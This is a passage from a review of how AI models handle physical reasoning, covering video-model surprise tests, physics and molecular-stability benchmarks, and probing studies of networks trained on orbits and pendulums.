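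The comparison is uneven. V-JEPA's answers came directly from its prediction errors, while the multimodal models had to identify in words which of two videos was impossible, so they could detect something odd and still fail to report it. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score for each model and type of event. *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested the original V-JEPA on GRASP with one fixed setting throughout and reported a score of 50.7%, which is chance level. Other differences, such as model size, may explain part of the gap.

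V-JEPA's results also varied with the type of event. On GRASP, a smaller version scored 98% at judging whether unsupported objects fall. Untrained networks scored 58% on the same videos, so crude visual cues revealed some of the answer. The smaller version was not significantly better than untrained networks at judging collisions or whether solid objects block each other.

An object that vanishes or jumps across the screen breaks the laws of physics, but it also produces a pattern of movement that is rare in any video. V-JEPA might respond only to the rare pattern. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) tested this by mirroring videos, turning them upside down and playing them backwards, all of which preserve the basic statistics of movement. A falling ball still falls in a mirrored video, but it rises in an upside-down or reversed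 one. On the GRASP videos, V-JEPA's measured surprise increased for the upside-down and reversed versions but not for the mirrored ones, as expected if it has learned about gravity and inertia. On the IntPhys videos, its surprise increased only for the mirrored versions.

Hristov and colleagues designed a clearer test for V-JEPA 2. A sphere falls towards a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the opening. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the sphere stopped, in both settings, so the error depended on how the sphere moved and not on whether the movement was possible. With a single cut-off for what counts as impossible, it correctly classified 80.7% of the videos with the opening but only 27.1% of those with the platform. In another experiment,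 replacing clips with a single repeated frame raised the average error, although a frozen picture should be very easy to predict.

Similar doubts apply to surprise scores in general. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that most tests add up surprise over large areas of the screen or long stretches of time, so nobody can tell whether the model reacted to the violation or to something else in the scene. A model with a poor surprise score may still represent the difference between possible and impossible events. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes trained on video models' internal activity distinguished the two in IntPhys 2 with roughly 55% to 68% accuracy.

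A model can be about as accurate as people and still make different mistakes. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 predicted the outcomes of physical events in videos with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for people. But it disagreed with people on 26.4% of the videos, while people disagreed with each other on only 4.8%, which means that people mostly make the same mistakes as each other. V-JEPA 2 was about 10 points worse than people on falling dominoes, where each event depends on the one before.

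### Measuring objects in videos

Landing a ball in a cup requires numerical estimates, unlike judging whether an event is possible. QuantiPhy, the test by Li and colleagues in which the best model nearly matched people, tests such estimates with 3,355 questions about 569 videos. Each question gives one real-world measurement, such as the width of a billiard ball, which the model can use to convert pixels into real sizes and speeds. The conversion takes very little physics, so most errors should come from measuring the video or using the scale.

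Many models seem to answer without measuring what the video shows. When Li and colleagues removed the video, ChatGPT-5.1 lost 17 points, but Grok 4.1 lost only 3, from 47.5 to 44.3, and ChatGPT-5's score rose from 34.2 to 50.8. These models were probably guessing from the usual sizes and speeds of objects. When a video showed a falling object, ChatGPT-5.1 often gave an acceleration close to the textbook value of 9.8 m/s², even if the object accelerated differently.

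Li and colleagues also told the models to work in steps: measure the pixels, calculate the scale, then convert. This should have helped if the models could measure but weren't doing so. Instead, most got worse, because early measurement errors carried through the calculation. ChatGPT-5.1, which dates from November 2025 and is the newest model on the leaderboard, fell from 56.1 to 27.7. ChatGPT-5 improved to 53.7, so the weak point differed between models.

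In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models that take images and text on properties that are even harder to judge from a video, such as density and stiffness. They placed scanned household objects in scanned real scenes, simulated how the objects fall and collide, and generated 141,000 four-option questions. In most model families, the largest model scored between 25% and 35%, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 were among the best, but InternVL2.5-78B, an older model that anyone can download, came close.

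Several variations of the test help to locate the problem:

- The researchers covered up the object in question. Twelve of 31 models then scored higher, so they can't have relied much on seeing it.
- They circled the object or described where it was. This helped mainly small models, so the larger ones could probably find the object already.
- They added a physical fact, such as the object's approximate mass. This helped almost every model, although it may have only made guessing easier.

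The models recognised materials fairly well (42.6%) but did much worse at estimating properties such as density and mass (23.6% to 34.0%). Cavada and colleagues didn't test people, who might also find it difficult to choose between four values for the stiffness of a toy. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models understand less than people do.

### Billiard balls and chain reactions

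Other tests use a still picture and ask what will happen next. In *BilliardPhys-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show models a table with seven balls, an arrow for the direction of the cue ball and its speed in figures. The model has to predict which balls and which walls the cue ball will hit, and where every ball will be after one to five seconds. The prompt states the laws of motion, so a model doesn't need to recall them. A ball with starting speed v₀ travels

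s = v₀t − ½μgt²

in a time t, as long as it hasn't stopped. With the benchmark's very low friction, μ = 0.002, friction shortens the path by about 1 cm in one second and about 25 cm in five. A model can ignore friction over one second but not over five, and a small error in direction also grows after every bounce.

GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, at 73.6%, followed by GPT-5.4-Pro at 72.3%. Scores fell as the time increased. GPT-5.5 placed 86.9% of the balls correctly after one second and more than 60% after five seconds. Nobody has measured how well people do on this test.

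GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% when predicting which balls the cue ball would hit, while GPT-5.4-Pro, which reasons for longer, averaged 78.0%. Both models received the same picture and the same physical laws, which suggests that the gap comes from reasoning rather than sight or knowledge. Wang and colleagues describe a "stasis bias", in which models that are unsure predict no collision. This bias can't fully explain GPT-5.4's score, because the designers chose the friction so that collisions happen in about half of the scenes, and a model that always predicted no collision would be right at least about half the time. GPT-5.4 may have predicted collisions that didn't happen, or the grader may have had trouble with its answers.

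*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested newer models and did more to separate the causes of failure. Each picture shows a side view of ramps, ledges, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes on a grid, with several people in the way. Someone pushes a ball, and the model has to predict who dies. The 854 pictures form 427 pairs. The pictures in each pair differ in one measurement, such as the width of a counterweight, which decides whether one particular person survives. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures scores 50% on that person and never gets both pictures right.

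Ferrara asked each question with increasing help: none, a reminder to consider quantities, a pointer to the decisive step, and the calculation for that step with the numbers it needs. The table shows results for the 124 pictures on which most of the newest models were compared.

| Model | Decisive person, no help | Decisive person, with calculation | Both pictures right, no help | Both pictures right, with calculation |
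|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% | 47% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 69% | 88% | 27% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57% | 90% | 16% | 52% |

With so few pictures, differences of a few points between models mean little. On the full set of 854 pictures, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol both scored 75% on the decisive person without help, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%.

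To check whether the models were misreading the pictures, Ferrara replaced them with text listing the exact position of every object. Three Claude models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, improved by at most 6 points, so misreading explains few of their errors. Pointing out the decisive step helped Sonnet 5.5 but made little difference to the other two. With pictures, only the written-out calculation raised all three models' scores to between 82% and 91%.

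Ferrara concludes that the models can't get from the picture to the number that decides the outcome. This is plausible, but that last hint gives two kinds of help. Suppose a ball rolls off a ledge of height h towards a person. It lands v√(2h/g) from the ledge, and the hint supplies both this formula and the speed v. Without the hint, the model has to work out v from all the ramps and collisions before the ledge. It may use the right formula and still get v wrong, so the test can't show whether the models lacked the formula or the speed.

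The models also had no tools. A model that could write and run a simulation from the exact positions might do much better, as GPT-5 did on CritPt when it could run code. Ferrara didn't test people, and many people would probably fail to notice that a counterweight is a quarter of a square wider. Still, the models were badly calibrated. When four of the Claude models gave the decisive person at least an 80% chance of either dying or surviving, they were right only 59% to 63% of the time.

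### Collisions under altered laws

A model can answer many questions about collisions by recalling how they usually turn out, so Sreekumar and Boddeti changed the physical laws in their simulated worlds. In one world, a moving object hits another of equal mass and continues at the same speed instead of stopping and passing its motion on. In another, only red objects can pass through others. The model receives a few example videos with questions and answers, then the first frame of a new scene, and chooses among four possible outcomes.

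Most models did worse in scenes with altered physics than in matching scenes with ordinary physics. GPT-4.1 Mini got 74% right when equal objects collided normally and 5% when the moving object kept its speed. Gemini 2 Flash fell from 92% to 11% when red objects could pass through others. Both low scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so these models probably kept predicting the ordinary outcome even after the examples had shown something else.

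Some models did well in the altered worlds by copying a pattern in the written answers rather than learning from the videos. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated ones but kept the written questions and answers, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of the combinations of model and world. When they kept the videos and removed the helpful text, accuracy fell sharply for almost all of the 13 open models.

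The same shortcut makes the results for ordinary physics hard to interpret. One question is what happens to an object's vertical speed when it hits a vertical wall, and the right answer is that it doesn't change. LLaVA-OneVision got this right 4.5% of the time without examples and 99.4% with three. Three examples are unlikely to have taught it mechanics. It may have already known the law and misunderstood the question, or it may have learned only which answer to give. All the models in this test are from 2025 or earlier.

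### Experiments in a simulator

Chan and colleagues' test, PhysMent, uses no pictures. A model works in a physics simulator through text commands that push objects, advance the clock or read a position, and it has to find the missing information itself before it answers. The readings are exact, so errors can't come from poor vision.

Some of the 105 scenes need only one good experiment. To find out which of two equally large spheres is hollow, a model can roll both down the same slope. A thin hollow sphere takes about 9% longer than a solid one because its mass is farther from the centre. Other scenes need a series of experiments, each depending on the last. To measure static friction, for example, a model can tilt a ramp little by little until a block starts to slide. If this happens at 20°, the coefficient of friction is tan 20°, or 0.36. In one such scene, a model read off the angle at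 which the ramp already stood and submitted an answer after two of its five rounds. If that ramp stood at 30°, using its angle would give a coefficient of 0.58.

Seven models had between 5 and 20 rounds to solve each scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 29.5% with 5 rounds to 66.7% with 20, the best result of any model. GPT-5.5 stayed near 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 near 40% however many rounds they had. More rounds helped only some models, which suggests that the others stopped experimenting too early or didn't use their observations well.

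Chan and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is carrying out long procedures rather than understanding the concepts. They cite scenes that need a long procedure but only one physical concept, where GPT-5.5 scored 36.7% and no other model scored above 25%. If they are right, scenes that need a long procedure and several concepts should be at least as hard, but GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on those. Each group has only 15 scenes, so the choice of scenes may affect the scores more than procedure length or the number of concepts does.

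The models' explanations give more direct evidence of how they reached their answers. Chan and colleagues checked how many of the numerical statements in each explanation came from a simulator reading. For GLM-5, 74% did, compared with 51% for DeepSeek R1, but DeepSeek R1 was slightly more accurate (48.5% against 45.2%). It probably relied more on physics learned in training, which works as long as the simulated objects behave as expected.

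## Judging molecular stability from atomic coordinates

The September 2026 ranking test by Semakin and colleagues measures whether language models can use lists of atomic coordinates to judge which shapes of a molecule are stable. Like the simulator readings in PhysMent, these lists give exact positions as text, and the model has to interpret them.

### Conformers, hydrogen bonds and strain

Parts of a molecule can rotate around many of its bonds, so the same molecule can take many shapes, called conformers. For example, a short carbon chain can have an OH group, an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom, at each end. When the chain is stretched out, the two groups are far apart. When it curls up, the hydrogen of one group can come close enough to the oxygen of the other to form a hydrogen bond, an attraction that typically lowers the energy by a few kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Curling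 also raises the energy through strain, because it can push atoms too close together and bend or twist bonds away from their lowest-energy angles.

The conformer with the lower energy is more stable. At room temperature, a gap of 2 kcal/mol makes the more stable conformer about 29 times as common as the other, if nothing else favours either shape. Suppose that, relative to the stretched shape, a hydrogen bond lowers the energy of the curled shape by 3 kcal/mol and strain raises it by 1, so the curled shape is more stable by 2 kcal/mol. In a stiffer molecule, where strain raises the energy by 5 kcal/mol, the stretched shape is more stable by 2 kcal/mol even though it has no hydrogen bond.

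### The test and its scores

The 28 models each received 30 conformers, or shapes, of each of 27 organic molecules, for a total of 810. The text for one molecule was usually about 29,000 characters long, nearly all of it coordinates. The models had no tools and didn't get the molecules' names. For each molecule, they had to explain their reasoning and then list the 30 shapes from most to least stable. They did this three times, with the shapes presented in a different order each time.

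Semakin and colleagues calculated the reference energies with density functional theory, a quantum-chemical method that approximates how a molecule's electrons behave. They scored only the 3,802 of 11,745 conformer pairs whose energies differed by at least 2 kcal/mol. To check the method, they recalculated the energies of ten molecules with a more accurate method, and both gave the same order for all 1,213 such pairs.

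The score is Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that a model puts in the right order and D is the number it puts in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, random rankings average 0 and a completely reversed ranking scores −1. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. A model that orders 84 of 100 pairs correctly, for example, has a tau of (84 − 16)/100, or 0.68.

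For comparison, three force fields were run on the same conformers. A force field estimates a molecule's energy by adding up terms for stretched bonds, bent angles, twists, and attraction or repulsion between atoms that aren't bonded.

| Method | Introduced | Tau, all pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF94 (force field) | 1996 | 0.93 | about 97% |
| GFN-FF (force field) | 2020 | 0.72 | about 86% |
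| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.67 | about 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.61 | about 81% |
| UFF (force field) | 1992 | 0.23 | about 62% |

UFF is a weak baseline here because the study's version leaves out the attraction between electric charges, which is a large part of a hydrogen bond. MMFF94 is a better standard for small organic molecules, and it made about a fifth as many mistakes as GPT-6 Astra. However, MMFF94 and UFF had the advantage of also receiving a list of which atoms are bonded, while the language models, like GFN-FF, had to infer the bonds from the coordinates.

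### The hydrogen-bond shortcut

In 805 of the pairs, one conformer has more hydrogen bonds than the other. The conformer with more hydrogen bonds is the more stable one in 715 of these, or 89%. A model can get all 715 right just by counting hydrogen bonds. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the first to score close to 1 on these pairs, better than MMFF94, and many later models did the same.

In the other 90 pairs, the conformer with more hydrogen bonds is less stable, as with the curled shape of the stiff molecule. GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72 on these pairs, so it ordered about 14% of them correctly. Every other model that beat MMFF94 on the 715 pairs did worse. Models that did better on the 715 pairs generally ordered more of the 90 pairs incorrectly.

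These 90 pairs are a harsh test because they are the ones in which the most obvious clue is misleading. Even a method that gives hydrogen bonds their proper weight should do worse on them than on other pairs, and GFN-FF scored close to 0. But GPT-6 Astra scored far lower, at −0.72, so it probably gives hydrogen bonds too much weight. The exact figure is uncertain because one unusual conformer can appear in up to 29 pairs.

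The shortcut explains only a small part of the best scores. A model that followed it in the 805 pairs and guessed in the rest would order about 58% of all pairs correctly, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.16. That is much of what many weaker models achieved, but GPT-6 Astra ordered about 84% of pairs correctly.

### Pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds

The remaining 2,997 pairs have equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, and in 2,739 of them neither conformer has any. Counting hydrogen bonds can't help with these pairs, but scores on them still rose from one generation of models to the next.

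| Method | Introduced | Tau, equal counts | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | January 2025 | 0.00 | about 50% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.06 | about 53% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 0.23 | about 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.30 | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.55 | about 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.66 | about 83% |
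| UFF | 1992 | 0.42 | about 71% |
| GFN-FF | 2020 | 0.66 | about 83% |
| MMFF94 | 1996 | 0.93 | about 97% |

With only 27 molecules, some of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra is clearly better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.81. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored higher than UFF, and neither lead is statistically significant. Some recent models still scored close to guessing, including Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, which came out in April 2026 and scored 0.02.

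Model size explains little of the improvement, accounting for only 23% of the variation in scores among the 16 models with published parameter counts. Longer reasoning may matter more. Qwen 3.8 27B is the same size as Qwen 3.6 27B but wrote about four times as much reasoning, and it scored 0.20 compared with 0.07. The two models also had different training, so longer reasoning may not be the reason for the higher score.

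Accuracy varied greatly from molecule to molecule, and the models had the most trouble where ring strain determined the stability ranking. Ring strain is the extra energy a molecule has because its bonds are bent and twisted to close a chain of atoms into a ring. A model can spot a hydrogen bond by checking one distance and one angle, but to estimate ring strain it has to add up the effects of many small distortions.

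### Could the models have remembered the answers?

Twenty-five of the molecules come from GEOM, a public dataset that includes the conformers' energies. Rotating the coordinates changed their digits but not the distances between atoms, so a model might still have recognised a molecule. To test recall separately, Semakin and colleagues asked 13 models to estimate the published energy of one conformer of each molecule, and encouraged them to use anything they remembered. The estimates were inaccurate, and models with better estimates weren't much better at ranking.

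Memorisation is a problem in other chemistry tests. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) checked 22 models on 12 datasets of molecular properties. It tested whether the models' answers matched the second and third digits of published values more often than knowing only the overall distribution of values would allow. Five datasets accounted for most of the matches. On one of them, a model's median error was 0.02 kcal/mol, far below the measurements' assumed uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol, so the model was almost certainly repeating published values.

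When the models reasoned more, the number of model and dataset combinations with signs of memorisation rose from 47 to 89 out of 264. A recall test can therefore miss values that a model would retrieve with more reasoning. However, Busch and colleagues found the most memorisation in datasets whose molecules appear in many documents, and the energy of a particular conformer is much more obscure than a boiling point.

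The conformer study's best safeguard against memorization is its pair of molecules with unpublished conformers. Semakin and colleagues ranked all 27 molecules by the models' average accuracy, and the smaller of these two came 12th. A rank near the middle is what one would expect if the models weren't relying on memory, though this is only one molecule.

### Does scientific language explain the errors?

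Semakin and colleagues argue that language models have trouble recognizing what scientific language doesn't describe well. Chemists write precisely about hydrogen bonds and know roughly how much each one lowers a molecule's energy, so a model trained on their writing learns to find hydrogen bonds in coordinates. Chemists have no equally precise way to describe the combined effect of many small strains in words. Semakin and colleagues compare this to linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people speak shapes how they think.

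The main evidence comes from the models' explanations. On pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, GPT-5 scored about 0.5 when its explanations often mentioned hydrogen bonds, but was close to guessing when they rarely did. Mentions of strain had no such relationship with accuracy. The weakest models, however, ranked poorly no matter how often they mentioned hydrogen bonds.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The relationship appears mainly across different molecules, and molecules that lead a model to mention hydrogen bonds may be easier for other reasons. Strain may also have come up too rarely to show a pattern. In the explanations of Muse Glimmer 30B, "ring strain" appeared about 0.3 times per 1,000 words, compared with 42 times for hydrogen-bond terms. As the paper acknowledges, a written explanation may leave out how the model reached its answer.

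The prompt listed hydrogen bonds and ring strain as things to consider. Without these hints, Muse Glimmer 30B used hydrogen-bond terms 32% less often, but its score on equal-count pairs did not fall (0.20 with the hints, 0.26 without). The hints therefore don't explain this model's accuracy. The result also suggests that mentioning hydrogen bonds more often doesn't in itself improve a ranking.

A simpler explanation is that strain is harder to calculate. Chemists can already describe strain precisely in formulas, and MMFF94 uses such formulas to order about 97% of the equal-count pairs correctly. Specialised models have a similar weakness. *3DCS* (Wang et al.) tested numerical descriptions of molecules from machine-learning models and found that they respond strongly to changes in shape but correspond poorly to energy, so dependence on human language is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

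The language argument also explains the best models' results less well, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 ranked conformers accurately even when they hardly mentioned hydrogen bonds. Semakin and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to quantify effects that chemists haven't yet quantified, or found another way to handle spatial tasks through language. The models may also just calculate distances and add up rough energy terms, much as a force field does.

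These results apply to isolated molecules, because the reference energies leave out solvent. In water, a molecule can form hydrogen bonds with the water around it, so a hydrogen bond between its own two ends may lower its energy much less. A model that overvalues hydrogen bonds could make even more mistakes in water, but the study didn't test this.

### Building molecules instead of ranking them

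The conformer study gave the models finished shapes, but in other tests the models have to generate the coordinates themselves. General-purpose models do this poorly without extra training, though the text format is not the cause. *How Well Can Frontier Large Language Models Generate Structures?* (2026) reports that language models with further training on molecular geometries predicted the shapes of small molecules better than specialised deep-learning models. The best results came from a format that describes each atom's position by distances and angles to other atoms, so the description stays the same when the whole molecule is rotated.

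*Do Language Models Dream of Binding Molecules?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on designing molecules to fit a pocket in a protein. The models often met explicit requirements, such as placing a certain group at a given position, but their molecules often had atoms too close together. Specialised models did better. As in the conformer study, the general-purpose models handled single, clearly stated features better than the combined effect of many contacts.

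Software tools can do some of this work. *El Agente Estructural* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave a model tools for turning or replacing parts of a molecule, because the model could corrupt the structure if it moved atoms with its own code. *AtomWorld* (2025) similarly found that models could add atoms to crystal structures fairly consistently but had great difficulty with rotations.

*Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes MolDraft, the newest test of this kind. Nine models tried to turn 300 chemical drawings into three-dimensional structures, using code, images of their own work and a program that adjusts a structure to lower its energy. GPT-6 Astra built 76.0% correctly, GPT-6.1 Sol 71.3%, Claude Opus 5 57.7% and the lowest-scoring model 25.0%. The average across models fell from 65.0% for the smallest fifth of the molecules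 to 38.0% for the largest fifth, and every model did worse on molecules containing metals.

These scores don't measure judgement of stability, because the grader accepts any conformer of the right molecule, whatever its energy. In one failed attempt, GPT-6.1 Sol overlooked two bold lines in the drawing that showed which way two bonds point. Instead, it built all four possible arrangements and kept the one with the lowest energy, which was a different molecule.

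## Physical knowledge in the models' internal activity

A model's written explanation can leave out how it reached its answer, so researchers also examine the network itself. Each layer turns a text or video into a long list of numbers, called the layer's activity, which researchers can read or change.

### Training and checking a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents the height of a table from which a ball rolls. They give it 1,000 descriptions of such falls and record the list of numbers h that one layer produces for each. They then fit a linear probe,

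ŷ = w · h + b,

where ŷ is the estimated height. On 800 of the falls, they look for the weights w and the constant b that give the smallest errors, and they test the result on the other 200. The network itself stays the same. A common score is R², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always giving the average height.

A probe can score well because of what it learns in its own training, especially if it is a small neural network rather than a linear formula. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give every type of ball a random number and train the same probe to produce it. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these numbers, so if the probe learns them easily, its score on the real test probably also comes largely from the probe's own training. Researchers can also train a probe on the raw input to check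 that the height is harder to read there than in the network's activity.

Even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its current state. A linear probe read the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. But the pendulum's angle and speed determine its next state, so the network could predict it without using the energy.

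### Changing the activity

An intervention is a stronger test. Researchers could run a network on a fall from 0.8 m and replace the part of its activity that encodes the height with the value for a 1.8 m fall. If the network uses the height, its predicted fall time should rise from 0.40 s to about 0.61 s. If the prediction stays the same, the network probably doesn't use the information the probe found.

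Liao and Cao did this with the pendulum's energy. They took the activity h(s) for one state s and gave it the energy of another state s′:

h<sub>new</sub> = h(s) + û (û · h(s′) − û · h(s)),

where û is the direction in which the probe reads the energy. The rest of the activity stays the same. The change in the prediction had almost no correlation with the change in energy (−0.01), and overwriting the energy had no more effect than overwriting a random direction. They then trained a new output on the same activity to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. This time the correlation was 0.97. The new output had to get the energy from somewhere, so the result is unsurprising, but it confirms that the method detects information that is in use.

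A network can also store several copies of the same information, so overwriting one may have no effect even if the network uses that information. Still, the difference between storing information and using it matters in practice. Liao and Cao compared models from which a probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly, and found that how much the models used it closely predicted their accuracy on unfamiliar data (r = 0.97).

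These methods became well known in 2023, when Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others reported that a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello kept track of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found that the results of a linear probe depend on whether it classifies pieces as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study how a model learns instead of what its activity contains. In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues judged a model's implicit world model by its outputs on one fixed task. With the newer inductive bias probe, researchers give a model a few examples of a new task and test what it predicts for cases the examples don't cover. A model that has learned how a world works should treat two situations alike if they are the same in that world.

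Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five squares who starts on square 1. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a world model, meaning a rule that assigns a state to every input. Here the state is the walker's square.
2. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 examples of move sequences with the label of the square where each one ends.
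3. Train the model further on these examples and record its answers for new sequences.
4. Return to the original model and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences across all 100 versions.

This gives two scores, which Vafa and colleagues call R-IB and D-IB:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = P(different answers | different states)

A model that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on R-IB but fail D-IB. Both scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although the next move it gave the highest probability was always legal.

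A model with low scores can still have learned something it can reuse. In Othello, a transformer trained on game records had about the same R-IB as an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71) and a lower D-IB (0.62 against 0.84). But when both learned to tell which colour had more pieces on the board, the one trained on game records was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such models often track just enough of the board to determine which moves are legal.

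### A transformer trained on orbits

For the physics test, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets didn't move.

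In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The new tasks were simple functions of this state. The researchers compared the transformer with an oracle, a model that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then tested one particular function of the state, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun,

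F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the transformer further on 1% of the force values for the planets of our solar system, and its estimates for the rest were poor. This test required less than knowledge of Newton's law. The oracle succeeded by using the forces from the two most similar known states, so the transformer mainly had to recognise which states were alike.

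In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a software search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the transformer's force estimates. Five samples of the estimates produced five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance. The oracle's estimates produced Newton's formula every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applies a different law to each sample. A simpler explanation may be that no short formula fits its estimates, so the software finds a different bad fit each time.

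The comparison with the oracle is not entirely fair, because the oracle received the planets' masses and the transformer did not. Light and heavy planets fall towards the sun at the same rate, so an orbit contains almost no information about the planet's mass. But the missing masses can't explain the whole failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/e<sup>r</sup>, was still wrong.

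### Replies and new training set-ups

Accurate prediction isn't always enough to identify a law, even in principle. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare Newton's gravity with a spring-like force proportional to distance. They choose units in which both forces cause an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1. An object that circles at this distance moves identically under both, so a recording of its motion can't show which force is acting. If the object instead starts at rest at a distance of 2, gravity accelerates it at 1/4 and the spring-like force at 2.

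Vafa and colleagues' transformer had better data than this, because many of its training orbits were ellipses. The sun is at one focus of the ellipse under gravity but would be at the centre under a spring-like force. The data therefore distinguished the two laws, so the transformer's failure must have another cause.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training set-up. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training its representations of symbols for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those of any other two. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these representations with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the past positions during training so that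 it would learn to tolerate errors in its own predictions. They also varied how many past positions the network received.

A probe could read the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) from a network given only the current and previous positions. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but probes could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The networks given more history therefore seem to work from the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did, rather than from the force, as Newton did. These networks also predicted positions more accurately, so training a network only to forecast does little to favor Newton's method.

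The near-perfect result for force is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

r<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ 2r<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t−1</sub> + (F/m)Δt²,

where r<sub>t</sub> is the planet's position at step t and m is its mass. Anyone who knows three successive positions can find F/m by adding and subtracting them, which a linear probe can do too. A network that holds the last two positions and predicts the next one well is therefore likely to contain the force in readable form. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not overwrite the force to see whether the predictions changed.

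In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but changed the measurement instead of the training. They argue that the extra training in the inductive bias probe destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They tested several methods on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
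| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Further training of the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Further training of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The force was clearly easier to read from the network's internal activity than from the raw input. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage from further training to the narrow range of training examples, in which every star had the same mass. The network could fit these examples while losing information about distance and speed.

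This explains only part of the original failure, because Vafa and colleagues' larger test included stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and still didn't produce Newton's law. The unchanged network also contained the law only imprecisely. The probe's estimates were off by about a quarter on average, and the formula that fitted them combined a 1/r² term with a remainder that also depended on the distance and the star's mass. A probe on an unchanged network can show that the network represents the force, but Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network would use it when learning something new.

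Training a network further in order to test it can also overstate what the network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova. Probes on the unchanged networks estimated the supernova's energy with a correlation of only about 0.2, but further training raised the correlation to 0.71, probably because the networks learned the answer during the test.

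Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, added physics to the training. They trained their orbit transformer to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as predict positions. Its forecasts improved, although they didn't use the extra output. The researchers caution that better estimates of a physical quantity don't automatically make long forecasts more reliable. In a separate pendulum model, they used learned equations of motion to generate the forecast, and the typical error in the angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

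### From orbit transformers to language models

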